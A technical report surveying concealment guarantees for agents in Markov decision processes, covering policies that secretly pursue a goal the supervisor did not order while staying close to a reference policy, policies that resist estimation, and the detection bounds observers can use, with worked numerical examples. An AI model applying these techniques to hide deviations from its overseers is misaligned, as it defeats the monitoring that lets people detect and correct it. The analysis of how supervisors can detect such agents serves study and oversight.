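# Concealment guarantees for agents in Markov decision processes: what they assume and where they fail

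## What a concealment guarantee says and what it takes for granted

A concealment guarantee is a proved bound on what an observer can detect or infer about an agent, given stated assumptions. Researchers in control theory and automated planning prove such bounds for agents that act in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence when outcomes are partly random. The agent may be a patrol robot that should pass for ordinary traffic, a delivery drone that hides its destination, or a machine that secretly does a different job from the one it was ordered to do. Depending on the paper, a supervisor, an opponent, a warden or a detector watches the agent; this report calls each of them an observer.

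Such a bound can be mathematically correct and still be of little use in a real case. The proof concerns an observer whose knowledge, observations and test are specified by the researchers. Real observers may know or see more. Judging a guarantee therefore mostly means examining its premises, and identifying them requires some definitions.

### Processes, policies and paths

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and the dynamics, which give the probability P(s, a, q) that taking action a in state s leads to state q. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some versions add a reward for each step. Others specify a target state and concern the probability that the agent ever reaches it.

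A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It is stationary if the action probabilities depend only on the current state. The policy and the dynamics together determine the probability of every possible sequence of states, and these probabilities make up the path distribution. An episode is one complete run of the task. The reference policy is the behaviour that the observer expects from an innocent agent.

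Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2021), in *Deception in Supervisory Control*, explain all this on a process with four states. The agent starts in s0, moves once, and then stays for good in s1, s2 or s3. At s0 it has three actions:

- α leads for certain to one of the two states s1 and s2.
- γ leads for certain to s3.
- β is a gamble, with probability 0.1 for s3 and 0.9 for s1 and s2 together (0.8 for one of them, 0.1 for the other).

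The supervisor tells the agent to play β every time, so an innocent agent ends in s3 with probability 0.1. For its own purposes, the actual agent needs to reach s3 with probability at least 0.2. There are only three paths, so each path distribution consists of three probabilities.

### Telling two policies apart

The likelihood ratio of a path is its probability under a suspect policy divided by its probability under the reference. In a likelihood-ratio test, the observer adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all the paths seen and flags the agent when the total reaches some threshold c. The test may flag an innocent agent (a false alarm) or fail to flag a concealed one (a miss). Raising c reduces false alarms but increases misses. When both policies are known exactly, no other test has a lower miss rate at the same false-alarm rate.

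Take a blunt agent that always plays γ. It ends in s3 every time. An observer who flags every visit to s3 has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per episode and never misses this agent. Now take an agent that plays β eight times in nine and γ once in nine. Its chance of reaching s3 is

8/9 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.2,

which is just what it needs. The same rule still raises false alarms at a rate of 0.1, but now misses the agent in 80 episodes out of 100.

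The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For the blunt agent, the largest difference is in the probability of visiting s3, which is 1 against 0.1, so the distance is 0.9. For the mixing agent, the probabilities of visiting s3 are 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

The papers on concealment mostly use another measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions A and R it is

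KL(A||R) = Σ A(x) ln( A(x) / R(x) ),

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is the expected log-likelihood ratio when A is the truth, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the blunt agent the sum has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 = 2.30 nats. For the mixing agent it is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444 nats.

The split between s1 and s2 does not affect the result, because mixing in γ multiplies both probabilities by 8/9. The penalty for making the direct move one time in nine is thus about a fiftieth of the penalty for making it every time.

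When the observer tests for the mixing agent, each episode that ends in s3 adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the observer's running total, and each episode that ends elsewhere subtracts 0.118. On average, the total rises by 0.0444 per episode if the agent is the mixing one and falls by 0.0367 if the agent is innocent. The two rates differ because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the difference can be large. For the blunt agent, KL(agent||reference) is 2.30, while KL(reference||agent) is infinite because an innocent agent often ends in s1 or s2 and the blunt one never does.

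No mixture that reaches s3 with probability at least 0.2 can have a KL divergence from the reference below 0.0444. By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Merging s1 and s2 into "not s3" gives a divergence of 0.0444 for any policy that reaches s3 with probability 0.2, and a larger one if the probability is higher, so the divergence before merging must be at least 0.0444.

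### Closeness to a reference policy

The example is a small case of the general problem that Karabag and colleagues solve. Among all policies π, find the one that minimises

KL(paths under π || paths under the reference), subject to Pr(π reaches the target) ≥ ν,

where ν is the success rate that the agent insists on, 0.2 above. They prove that a stationary policy attains the minimum and that the problem is convex, so a local optimum is also a global one. The minimum is then a property of the task. It is the least divergence that *any* agent can get away with if it wants the target that often, which makes it informative for the supervisor too.

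In longer tasks, the total divergence is a sum over the states where the agent departs from the reference. Each state contributes the KL divergence between the agent's next-state probabilities and the reference's, multiplied by the expected number of visits to that state. A small deviation at a state the agent is expected to visit a hundred times therefore adds a hundred times its KL divergence to the total.

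The paper's reasons for using KL rather than another distance include the likelihood-ratio test and Sanov's theorem, which describes how improbable it is for random samples to look untypical. If an innocent agent ran the task n times, the probability that s3 would appear in its record at least a fifth of the time is roughly exp(−0.0444n). For 100 episodes this comes to 0.012, while the exact binomial probability is 0.002. The theorem gives the correct rate of decay as n grows but doesn't guarantee the value at any given n, which matters for every result based on it.

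If the agent needs a transition that never occurs under the reference, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. In the second half of the four-state example, the agent needs to reach s3 with probability only 0.1, and the supervisor wants it to end in s1 or s2 with probability at least 0.9. If the supervisor orders "always β", the agent can obey and still succeed, with zero divergence. A supervisor who knows the agent's goal can instead order "always α", which serves the supervisor's purpose just as well and makes a single visit to s3 proof that the agent disobeyed.

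*Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a reference policy, which it calls nominal, but it caps the chance of detection directly. The observer computes the log-likelihood ratio of readings from possibly noisy sensors. The agent must keep the probability that this ratio exceeds a threshold ε at or below a chosen α (a small number here, not the action of the same name). This guarantee is in a way stronger than a low divergence, but it depends on ε. The mixing agent produces a ratio of ln 2 = 0.69 whenever it reaches s3. Over one episode, its detection probability is 0.2 if ε is 0.5 and zero if ε is 0.7, in which case the observer never flags anybody. A reader cannot tell from α alone which case applies.

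### Low estimability

Sometimes the observer just wants to learn the agent's habits, such as how often it turns left at a particular junction, without comparing them to any innocent behaviour. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that keep such habits hard to estimate.

The measure is based on Fisher information, which describes how much a random outcome reveals about an unknown parameter. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, one toss carries Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)) about p. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an observer's unbiased estimate of p from n tosses cannot have a variance below p(1 − p)/n. (An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, whatever the true value.) This lower bound is highest for a fair coin and falls to zero for a coin that always lands the same way.

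A state with several possible successors is a many-sided coin. Write P(s, q) for the probability that the agent, when in s, goes next to q. The transition information of s is

ι(s) = 1 / Σ P(s, q)(1 − P(s, q)),

with the sum running over the successors q. The expected total information of a policy is the sum over observed states of ι(s) times the expected number of visits to s. It grows if the agent's moves are lopsided, and it also grows if the agent shows itself too often.

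The two pull against each other in the paper's small example, a different four-state process from the one above. The observer sees the agent's moves out of s0 and s1. At s1 the choice affects nothing else, so the agent tosses a fair coin, with ι(s1) = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. At s0 one action leads to s1, where the agent leaks again, and the other avoids it. If p is the probability of the action that leads to s1, the expected total is

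1/(2p(1 − p)) + 2p.

Choosing between the two actions at s0 with a fair coin gives 2 + 1 = 3. The paper reports an optimum of 0.38 for the action that leads to s1 and 0.62 for the other, which gives 2.88. Minimising the formula by hand gives p = 0.387, but the curve is so flat there that the difference doesn't matter. The agent therefore makes its choice at s0 slightly easier to infer in order to be seen less often at s1.

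The guarantee proper is a lower bound on the observer's mean squared error. At an observed state w, an unbiased estimator has an error of at least

Pr(reach w)² / (expected visits to w × ι(w)).

For s1 in the example, this is 0.38²/(0.38 × 2) = 0.19 after one episode. The inequality applies only to unbiased estimates, and a fixed guess is not one. It therefore does not exclude an observer who never looks at the agent, guesses "half and half" at s1, and has an error of zero.

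The measure is also local, so it can miss predictable behavior at a larger scale, as one of the paper's experiments shows. The agent crosses four regions of 400 cells each, joined by bridges, and follows the policy with the least expected total information. Its individual steps are hard to predict, but it leaves each region by the same bridge, so an observer interested in which bridges it uses can learn this. Karabag and colleagues fixed the problem by penalizing predictable exits, which raised the expected number of observed moves from 82 to 98.

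A low-information policy is also not the same as acting as randomly as possible. In a second experiment, on an 11 by 11 grid, the researchers compared it with policies that make the whole path maximally unpredictable. When those policies had plenty of time, they wandered, and the observer's estimates improved because it collected many more samples of each local choice, so an agent can reveal its habits even when its path is unpredictable.

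### Remaining uncertainty about a secret

In other work the thing to hide is a specific fact, such as whether the agent is now in a certain room. Call the secret Z and everything that the observer sees Y. The conditional entropy

H(Z|Y) = −Σ P(z, y) log₂ P(z|y)

is the observer's average uncertainty about Z after looking, in bits. For a yes-or-no secret it lies between 0 (the observer always knows) and 1 (looking leaves the odds even). Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, define the leak as H(Z) − H(Z|Y), the uncertainty before looking minus the uncertainty after. They then search for the policy with the highest H(Z|Y) that still earns a required reward.

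Under the older standard, the observer only had to be less than certain of the secret. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, give the reason for dropping that standard. If the same observations came from a secret path with probability 0.99 and a harmless one with probability 0.01, the system would pass, even though the observer would be almost certain of the secret. The observer's remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy, would be 0.08 bits.

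They also work through a case small enough to check by hand. An agent at q0 can stay or jump, and a jump lands it in q1 or q2 with equal probability, for good. Each of these two states has its own sensor, which reports the agent's presence half of the time at each step. The episode lasts two steps, and the secret is whether the agent has ended in q1. If the agent jumps at once, the sensor has two chances to catch it, so it stays silent in a quarter of the episodes, and H(Z|Y) is 0.25 bits. If the agent waits one step and then jumps, the sensor has one chance, silence occurs half of the time, and H(Z|Y) is 0.5 bits. (The second policy is not stationary: it does different things at q0 at different times.)

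Half a bit of entropy can correspond to different error rates. In this case the observer knows the answer in half of the episodes and has to toss a coin in the rest, so it guesses wrongly a quarter of the time. An observer who is 89% sure in every episode also has half a bit of entropy, but is wrong only 11% of the time. The 2025 paper motivates the measure with Fano's inequality, which converts entropy into a minimum error rate. The printed version gives no bound for a yes-or-no secret, because its denominator is log(2 − 1) = 0. The sharper binary form does work, and gives a minimum error of 11% for half a bit.

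The strength of such guarantees depends heavily on the secret. In a grid world with four sensors, each reporting with 90% reliability, Shi, Bu and Fu found a policy that left the observer with 0.930 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about whether the agent ended in a secret cell. The binary bound implies that this observer errs at least about 34% of the time. When the secret was which of four corners the agent had started from, the same kind of optimisation left only 0.329 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 2, so the observer learned most of the information about the starting corner.

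The agent's policy affects H(Z) as well as H(Z|Y). An agent that never visits the secret cell leaks nothing, yet its H(Z|Y) is zero because there was no uncertainty about Z to preserve. H(Z|Y) is highest for agents that visit the cell about half the time, which may not be what someone who wants concealment intends.

A fourth family of results concerns the beliefs of one modelled observer. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) use a formula for the probability that an observer assigns to each possible goal after seeing part of a path, and choose the agent's policy to shift that probability in a desired direction. They assume that the agent knows the observer's formula, including how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses the same type of formula,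 and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) includes the modelled belief directly in the agent's reward. Such results hold for observers whose beliefs follow the formula.

### The closeness guarantee as an argument

The reasoning behind the closeness guarantee, as Karabag and colleagues set it out in 2021, fits in nine lines. The first six are premises.

1. The dynamics are common knowledge: "both the agent and the supervisor know the environment".
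2. The observer sees the sequence of states and nothing finer. It "observes the transitions, but not the actions of the agent".
3. Nothing else reaches the observer. The 2021 paper does not state this. The 2018 paper on estimability does, in so many words: the observer "has no side information".
4. The reference policy is fixed, and the agent knows it before choosing its own. The supervisor "provides a reference policy to the agent".
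5. The reference policy "is stationary".
6. The observer sees n complete paths, all from the same agent policy and independent of one another, and applies a likelihood-ratio test of that policy against the reference.
7. It follows that the expected log-likelihood ratio, if the agent is the concealed one, is n × KL(agent||reference).
8. The policy π* has the smallest such divergence among all policies that reach the target with probability at least ν.
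9. Therefore π* is, "in expectation", the policy most likely to escape detection among those that do the job.

Lines 1 to 6 are claims about a particular agent and a particular observer. Somebody has to check them in each case, because no proof can establish them.

Errors in these premises do not all affect the agent in the same way. The test in line 6 has the agent's own policy in the numerator, so it assumes that the observer knows exactly which deviation to look for, which few real observers do. Ma and colleagues state the same assumption openly and call it conservative, because an observer without that knowledge may do worse. If line 6 is wrong in this respect, the agent is safer than the guarantee suggests. Most errors in the other premises can make the agent less safe. If the dynamics are wrong, the agent miscalculates its divergence. If the observer has an extra source of information,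 its total includes terms that the agent never counted. If a supervisor quietly changes the reference, the agent stays close to a policy that nobody expects any more.

The papers assume stationarity for different reasons. The supervisory-control paper assumes a stationary reference for convenience, because with one that changes over time the agent would have to track time as well as state, and the computation would become very large. In the paper on estimability, the guarantee needs stationarity to be meaningful. If the agent's transition probabilities shift between observations, the observer has no fixed quantity to estimate and the Fisher information measures nothing. Karabag and colleagues give this as their reason for restricting the agent to stationary policies.

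The observer's knowledge varies even more. The entropy papers assume that it knows the dynamics, the agent's policy and a full description of its own sensors, and that only the states and actions are hidden. Learning how the agent plans would not help this observer, though an additional sensor would. The observer in the estimability paper knows much less and works "solely based on the observed transitions", although the error bound at any one state assumes it also knows the whole path and the true transition probabilities at every other state. Guarantees against these two observers are not comparable, even when each is given as a single number.

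The step to line 9 is looser than the rest. Lines 7 and 8 establish that π* has the lowest *expected* log-likelihood ratio, but detection depends on how often the ratio crosses the threshold, which the average does not determine. For the mixing agent in the four-state example, the observer's total grows by about 0.044 nats per episode. Finding how many episodes it takes for detection to become likely requires a separate calculation.

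## From divergence to the chance of being caught

The mixing agent's divergence of 0.0444 nats per episode does not tell a reader how often an observer will catch it. In the four-state example the answer takes only a binomial table. The likelihood ratio depends on nothing but the number of episodes that end in s3, so the test amounts to counting those visits (probability 0.1 per episode for an innocent agent, 0.2 for the mixing one) and flagging the agent when the count is high enough. Over 100 episodes the error rates are:

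| Observer flags at | False alarms | Misses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visits or more | 7.3% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| 16 visits or more | 4.0% | 12.9% | 16.8% |
| 18 visits or more | 1.0% | 27.1% | 28.1% |
| 20 visits or more | 0.2% | 46.0% | 46.2% |

An observer who flags any agent that makes 16 or more visits to s3 accuses an innocent agent 4% of the time. The same observer catches the mixing agent 87% of the time, even though that agent has the smallest divergence possible for an agent that must spend a fifth of its time in s3.

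In larger processes nobody can fill in such a table by hand, so the papers rely on general theorems. Some of these hold for any number of episodes. Others hold only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and they can be very inaccurate at 100 episodes.

### Bounds that hold at any number of episodes

Suppose the observer flags the agent whenever the record falls in some set E. The false-alarm rate is then R(E), the probability of E under the reference, and the miss rate is 1 − A(E), where A is the agent's distribution. Their sum is 1 − (A(E) − R(E)). The best E makes the difference A(E) − R(E) as large as possible, and that largest difference is the total variation distance. Hence, exactly,

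lowest possible (false alarms + misses) = 1 − TV.

The lowest sum in the table is 0.153, in the first row, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of 100-episode records is 0.847.

This identity makes total variation the natural measure of concealment, and Yu, Wei and Luo (2020), in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*, give it as a reason to prefer total variation to KL divergence. The trouble is that total variation is hard to compute for long records, whereas KL divergence simply adds up over independent episodes. Inequalities between the two are therefore useful. The best known is Pinsker's:

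TV ≤ √(KL/2).

It works well for small divergences. Above 2 nats the right-hand side exceeds 1, which total variation can never do, and the inequality gives no information. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which never becomes vacuous:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

One of his proofs is short. Summing the smaller of A(x) and R(x) over all outcomes x gives 1 − TV, and summing the larger gives 1 + TV. The product of these sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is at least the square of Σ √(A(x)R(x)), and by Jensen's inequality that square is at least exp(−KL).

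Both inequalities turn a divergence into a floor under the observer's errors. For the mixing agent, with KL(agent||reference) as the divergence, the floors compare with the exact values as follows:

| Episodes | Exact lowest sum of errors | Floor from Pinsker | Floor from Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.153 | none | 0.006 |

Total variation is symmetric, so the divergence in the other direction, KL(reference||agent), also gives a valid floor. Here it is the smaller of the two divergences, so its floors are slightly higher. At 100 episodes the floor is 0.013 instead of 0.006, which is still less than a tenth of the true value.

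Patil, Karabag and colleagues (2023), in *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach*, use a simpler version of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to justify minimising KL divergence. Their agent operates a surveillance drone and would rather fly in a battery-saving mode than at the high speed the supervisor wants. The supervisor sees actions as well as states. By the inequality, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test sum to at least ½ exp(−KL(agent||reference)). This bound is correct, but it is weakest when concealment is best. If the agent copies the reference perfectly, the true sum is 1 and the bound is 0.5. For one episode of the mixing agent, the true sum is 0.90 and the bound is 0.48.

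There is also a logical gap. A low divergence proves that detection is hard, but a high one does not prove that it is easy, because a floor can lie far below the thing it supports. An observer who wants an assurance of success needs a bound from above. The notes *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* prove one in terms of the Chernoff information, which is the largest value of

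−ln Σ A(x)^a R(x)^(1−a)

over exponents a between 0 and 1. The lowest sum of errors is at most exp(−C), with C the Chernoff information, and C also adds up over independent episodes. For the mixing agent it is 0.0101 nats per episode, less than a quarter of KL(agent||reference). How long must an observer watch to get the sum of errors down to 1%? By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, at least 107 episodes. By the Chernoff bound, about 455 are certainly enough. The true figure is roughly 330.

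### Limit theorems, and which way the divergence points

Karabag and colleagues appeal to Sanov's theorem, which concerns the record that an *innocent* agent leaves. Under the theorem, as stated in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026), the probability that the observed frequencies fall in a given set of distributions, such as all those that give s3 a probability of 0.2 or more, decays exponentially. The decay rate is the divergence of the set's "information projection" from the true distribution. The projection is the member of the set with the smallest such divergence, which here is the mixing agent's distribution, so the rate is 0.0444 per episode.

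*Asymptotic quantification of entanglement with a single copy* (2024) restates a bound for general sets that holds at every n but carries an extra factor of (n + 1)^(k−1), where k is the number of possible outcomes. With three outcomes and 100 episodes, the factor is 101² = 10,201 and the bound is about 120, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The factor disappears for convex sets, and the requirement "reach the target with probability at least ν" always defines a convex set, so exp(−0.0444n) is an upper bound here at every n, though a loose one. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives a sharper approximation for convex sets, with a correction that shrinks like 1/√n. Applied to this case in blocks of five episodes, to meet one of its conditions, it gives 0.0021 at 100 episodes, which is nearly exact.

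This describes the last row of the first table. The 0.2% is the false-alarm rate of an observer who waits for 20 visits. That observer misses the concealed agent 46% of the time, a rate unrelated to Sanov's theorem.

An observer usually works the other way round: it decides how many false alarms it can tolerate and then wants as few misses as possible. Stein's lemma covers this case. For any fixed false-alarm rate between 0 and 1, the lowest achievable miss rate after n episodes behaves like

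exp(−n × KL(reference||agent)),

up to terms in the exponent that grow more slowly than n. The divergence has changed direction. If the observer instead fixes the miss rate, the false-alarm rate decays with KL(agent||reference), the quantity that the papers on concealment usually minimise.

The two divergences can differ greatly, as the blunt agent, which always plays γ, shows. An observer that flags an agent only if all n episodes end in s3 never misses this one, which fits the infinite value of KL(reference||agent). The observer's false-alarm rate is 0.1ⁿ, or exp(−2.30n), which fits the value of 2.30 for KL(agent||reference). The order of the arguments is easy to lose track of. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019), the earlier version of their work, introduces KL(reference||agent) as its measure of deviation and a page later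 minimises KL(agent||reference). The 2021 version uses the second order in both places.

For the mixing agent, KL(reference||agent) is 0.0367, so Stein's exponent gives an estimated miss rate of exp(−3.67), or 2.5%, over 100 episodes. The true rate is 12.9% if the observer accepts 4% false alarms and 27.1% if it accepts 1%. The estimate is the same in both cases because the tolerated false-alarm rate affects only the slower-growing terms, which the exponent leaves out.

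Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, show how large the omitted terms can be. They use 50 tosses to test whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.25. Stein's exponent predicts an error of about one in a million in every case they compare, but the true error ranges from 0.001 to 0.098, depending on how small the other error has to be. A classical refinement due to Strassen adds a term in √n and one in ln n, but for the strictest requirement it gives 84, which is impossible for a probability. Their own formula, designed for very small error rates, gives 0.083 where the true error is 0.098.

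None of these approximations is reliable everywhere. In the four-state example with 4% false alarms, the true miss rate is 12.9%. Strassen's formula gives 18%, and the one Lungu and Kontoyiannis recommend gives 7%. Hoeffding's exponent, which they build on, gives 92% when used alone.

It is possible to do without a limit altogether. Burnashev (2022), in *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case*, derives upper and lower bounds on the best error rate that involve no limiting operation. Lungu and Kontoyiannis start from a particularly simple bound of this type. For any test and any number γ > 0 (not the action),

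misses ≥ (1/γ) × [1 − false alarms − Pr(R/A > γ)],

where R/A is the record's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the agent's policy, and an innocent agent produces the record. With 4% false alarms and the best choice of γ, about 1.53, the observer must miss the mixing agent at least 5.5% of the time. That is less than half the true rate, but unlike the 2.5% from Stein's exponent it is a guarantee.

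### An observer who decides when to stop

So far the observer has looked at a fixed number of episodes and then decided. A real supervisor can keep a running total of the evidence and raise the alarm as soon as there is enough. Abraham Wald developed the theory of these sequential tests in the 1940s.

In the simplest version, the observer adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new episode to the total and flags the agent when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate. The probability that an innocent agent *ever* reaches this threshold is at most α, however long the observer watches. For α = 0.01 the threshold is ln 100 = 4.61. The mixing agent's total rises by 0.0444 per episode on average, so Wald's approximation for the average time to detection is

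4.61 / 0.0444 ≈ 104 episodes.

The approximation ignores the overshoot, the amount by which the last step takes the total past the threshold. In this example, the total can cross the threshold only on a visit to s3, which adds ln 2 (about 0.69), so the overshoot is less than ln 2. The true average therefore lies between 104 and 119 episodes.

KL(agent||reference) measures how fast evidence builds up against a concealed agent, and halving it roughly doubles the average delay before the agent is flagged. KL(reference||agent) measures how fast evidence builds up in favour of an innocent agent. It matters to an observer who uses a second, lower threshold to clear agents and stop watching them. If that observer wants both error rates at 1%, Wald's formulas give about 101 episodes to flag the mixing agent and 123 to clear an innocent one. A test with a fixed number of episodes needs roughly 270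 for the same error rates.

A guarantee calculated for a fixed number of episodes can therefore flatter the agent if the observer is free to stop early. (These figures assume that the agent deviates from the first episode on. A change at an unknown time requires a different test.)

### What the "least detectable" policy minimises

The claim that the optimal policy is, "in expectation", the one most likely to escape detection is based on an average log-likelihood ratio, but the chance of detection also depends on the spread around that average. After 100 episodes, the mixing agent's total log-likelihood ratio has a mean of 4.4 nats and a standard deviation of 3.2, and flagging at 16 visits is equivalent to a threshold of 1.2. The agent goes undetected in the 12.9% of cases where its total falls below that threshold.

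The claim nevertheless holds in the four-state example, where no policy that does the job is harder to detect than the mixing agent, whatever the test and however many episodes the observer sees. Any such policy ends in s3 with probability 0.2 or more, so an observer who ignores the difference between s1 and s2 faces a problem at least as easy as detecting the mixing agent.

That argument works because the agent can raise the probability of s3 and leave the proportions of everything else untouched. An agent without that freedom may do better with a policy whose divergence is *higher*. Suppose it can do its secret job in either of two ways:

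- It can use a sealed door in 5% of episodes. An innocent agent uses the door once in a million episodes.
- It can use a back corridor in 40% of episodes. An innocent agent uses the corridor in 10%.

KL(agent||reference) is 0.49 nats for the door and 0.31 for the corridor, so an agent that minimises it takes the corridor. But over one episode, the observer's error probabilities sum to at least 0.95 against the door and only 0.70 against the corridor. Over ten episodes, the figures are 0.60 and 0.24. The door has a high divergence because a single visit is strong evidence against the agent, but most episodes include no visit, and the observer learns almost nothing from them. KL(reference||agent) reflects this, at 0.05 for the door and 0.23 for the corridor.

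Even a sequential observer may catch the corridor user first. At a 1% false-alarm level, Wald's approximation gives an average of 9 episodes to catch the door user and 15 to catch the corridor user. But the observer can't catch the door user before it first opens the door, which takes 20 episodes on average. Catching the corridor user takes between 15 and 19 on average. The approximation fails because the evidence from one visit to the door overshoots the threshold by several nats. So "in expectation" is best read as a claim about average delay under a sequential test whose threshold is high compared with the largest single piece of evidence.

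Karabag and colleagues support their choice of KL with an experiment on two processes, a random one with 21 states and a street map of part of San Francisco. On the map, the reference policy imitates average drivers, as estimated from traffic data, and passes a high-crime intersection with probability 0.28. The agent's task is to patrol that intersection, which it must reach with probability 0.9. Karabag and colleagues computed three policies for the agent. One minimises the KL divergence between path distributions, and the other two minimise the L1 and L2 distances between the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. They then ran 100 simulations of 100 paths for each policy.

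The KL policy had the lowest log-likelihood ratios of the three, as the theory predicts, but the paths from the other two policies were more probable under the reference. An observer who flags records that are improbable under the reference, without testing for a particular deviation, would therefore flag the KL policy most often, so the ranking of the policies depends on the test.

The researchers answer that the KL policy's paths look most like those of an innocent agent in the rare case where 90% of the innocent agent's paths pass the intersection. This is a correct reading of Sanov's theorem, but the case is extraordinarily rare. A path passes the intersection with probability 0.9 under the KL policy and 0.28 for an innocent agent, so by the data processing inequality the divergence is at least 0.85 nats per path. The probability that an innocent agent passes the intersection on at least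 90 of 100 paths is therefore at most exp(−85), or about 10⁻³⁷.

An observer of those 100 paths can simply count visits to the intersection and flag the driver at 60 or more, without computing a likelihood ratio. By the convex form of Sanov's theorem, this test's false-alarm and miss rates are both below one in a billion for any policy that reaches the intersection with probability 0.9. The experiment compares three policies that would all almost certainly be detected from 100 paths.

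### The grid experiment

Another experiment in the 2021 paper reports the divergence needed for a task on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in one of the other directions with probability 0.3. The reference policy heads for the green states as fast as possible and ends in the red state with probability only 0.0001. The agent's goal is to end in the red state with probability 0.3, which requires a divergence of at least 2.662 nats per episode.

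Under the optimal policy, the agent drifts left in its first steps, which an innocent agent might also do by bad luck because the moves are random. Near the left border, the reference policy also goes down, so the agent can follow it there without increasing the divergence. It deviates again only when it is close to the red state. If it ends up near the green states, it gives up on the red one, because deviations there are too conspicuous.

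How much of the 2.662 comes from the route, and how much from the destination? The data processing inequality answers this. Reduce each path to a single fact, whether it reached the red state, and the divergence of that fact is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.0001) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9999) = 2.40 − 0.25 = 2.15 nats.

No cleverness about the route can get the agent below 2.15. The manner of getting there accounts for the remaining 0.51.

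Karabag and colleagues call this agent easy to detect and attribute that to a reference policy that follows almost a single path. They therefore tried a looser reference policy, which reaches the red state with probability 0.001. The minimum divergence fell to 1.462 nats, and in their words the agent "becomes hard to detect".

The same calculation with 0.001 in place of 0.0001 gives 1.462 nats, which is the whole divergence to the precision reported, so the route now adds nothing. Among paths that reach the red state, the agent's are distributed as an innocent agent's would be, and the same is true among paths that do not. By this measure, the agent differs from an innocent one only in how often it reaches the red state, and it cannot avoid that difference.

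The agent is still not hard to detect. An observer who ignores the route and flags every visit to the red state catches it in 30% of episodes under either reference policy. Loosening the reference only raises the false-alarm rate, from 0.01% to 0.1% per episode. Over ten episodes, the observer catches the agent with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% and falsely accuses an innocent one with probability 0.1% under the strict reference or 1% under the loose one.

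The drop from 2.662 to 1.462 looks like a large gain because KL(agent||reference) is very sensitive to how rarely an innocent agent reaches the red state. KL(reference||agent), which governs misses at a fixed false-alarm rate, barely changes. For the red-state event, it is 0.356 nats under the strict reference and 0.350 under the loose one. This one-event calculation is worth doing before treating a low divergence as safe. It requires only the agent's required success rate and the reference's probability of reaching the same target, and it often shows that even the least detectable policy is easy to detect.

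### Guarantees for a stated number of observations

Engineers who study covert communication have quantified a similar problem more fully. A transmitter wants to send a radio message without a warden noticing any transmission. The warden, who is the observer here, sees a noisy signal n times and must decide whether it contains anything besides noise. The classical square root law states that over n uses of the channel, the transmitter can send on the order of √n bits while the warden's two error probabilities still sum to at least 1 − ε. The law describes large n, but real messages may be only about a hundred symbols long.

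Yan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels*, therefore fix n in advance and require the divergence over the *whole* transmission to satisfy

KL(innocent||transmitting) ≤ 2ε².

By Pinsker's inequality, the observer's error probabilities then sum to at least 1 − ε at that n. The transmitter provably does best by using every available channel slot and lowering its power in each one. More slots give the observer more data, but the total power the transmitter can hide still increases.

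The same calculation works for an agent in a decision process. If the four-state agent has to run 100 episodes and keep the sum of the observer's error probabilities at 0.9 or more, then ε is 0.1 and the total divergence may be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.0002 per episode. The agent can then visit s3 with probability 0.106 instead of 0.1, or 0.6 extra visits in 100 episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, it can make about 6 extra visits under the same guarantee. Hidden activity grows only tenfold when the number of observed episodes grows a hundredfold, in line with the square root law.

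Using Pinsker's inequality makes the condition stricter than necessary. Yan and colleagues also computed the observer's exact error rates and found that the transmitter could use more power than the divergence condition allows. The mixing agent shows the same gap. If it needs the observer's error rates to sum to at least 0.5, the divergence condition allows it to run for 13 episodes, while an exact binomial calculation allows 22.

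Yu and colleagues derived a formula for the total variation distance itself, without using the inequality, for a transmitter that uses random Gaussian signals. They also let the transmitter's power, relative to the noise, shrink with n as n^(−τ). If τ is greater than ½, the total variation distance tends to zero and the observer ends up no better than guessing. If τ is less than ½, it tends to 1, and the difference from 1 shrinks as fast as exp(−n^(1−2τ)/4), so the observer is almost never wrong about long transmissions.

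An agent that accumulates its secret gains over many episodes can, in principle, scale each deviation down in this way. An agent that must spend a fifth of *every* episode in s3 cannot, because its deviation per episode stays the same size however long the observer watches. Its concealment eventually fails, so a guarantee for such an agent has to state how many episodes it covers.

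## When the agent does not know the dynamics

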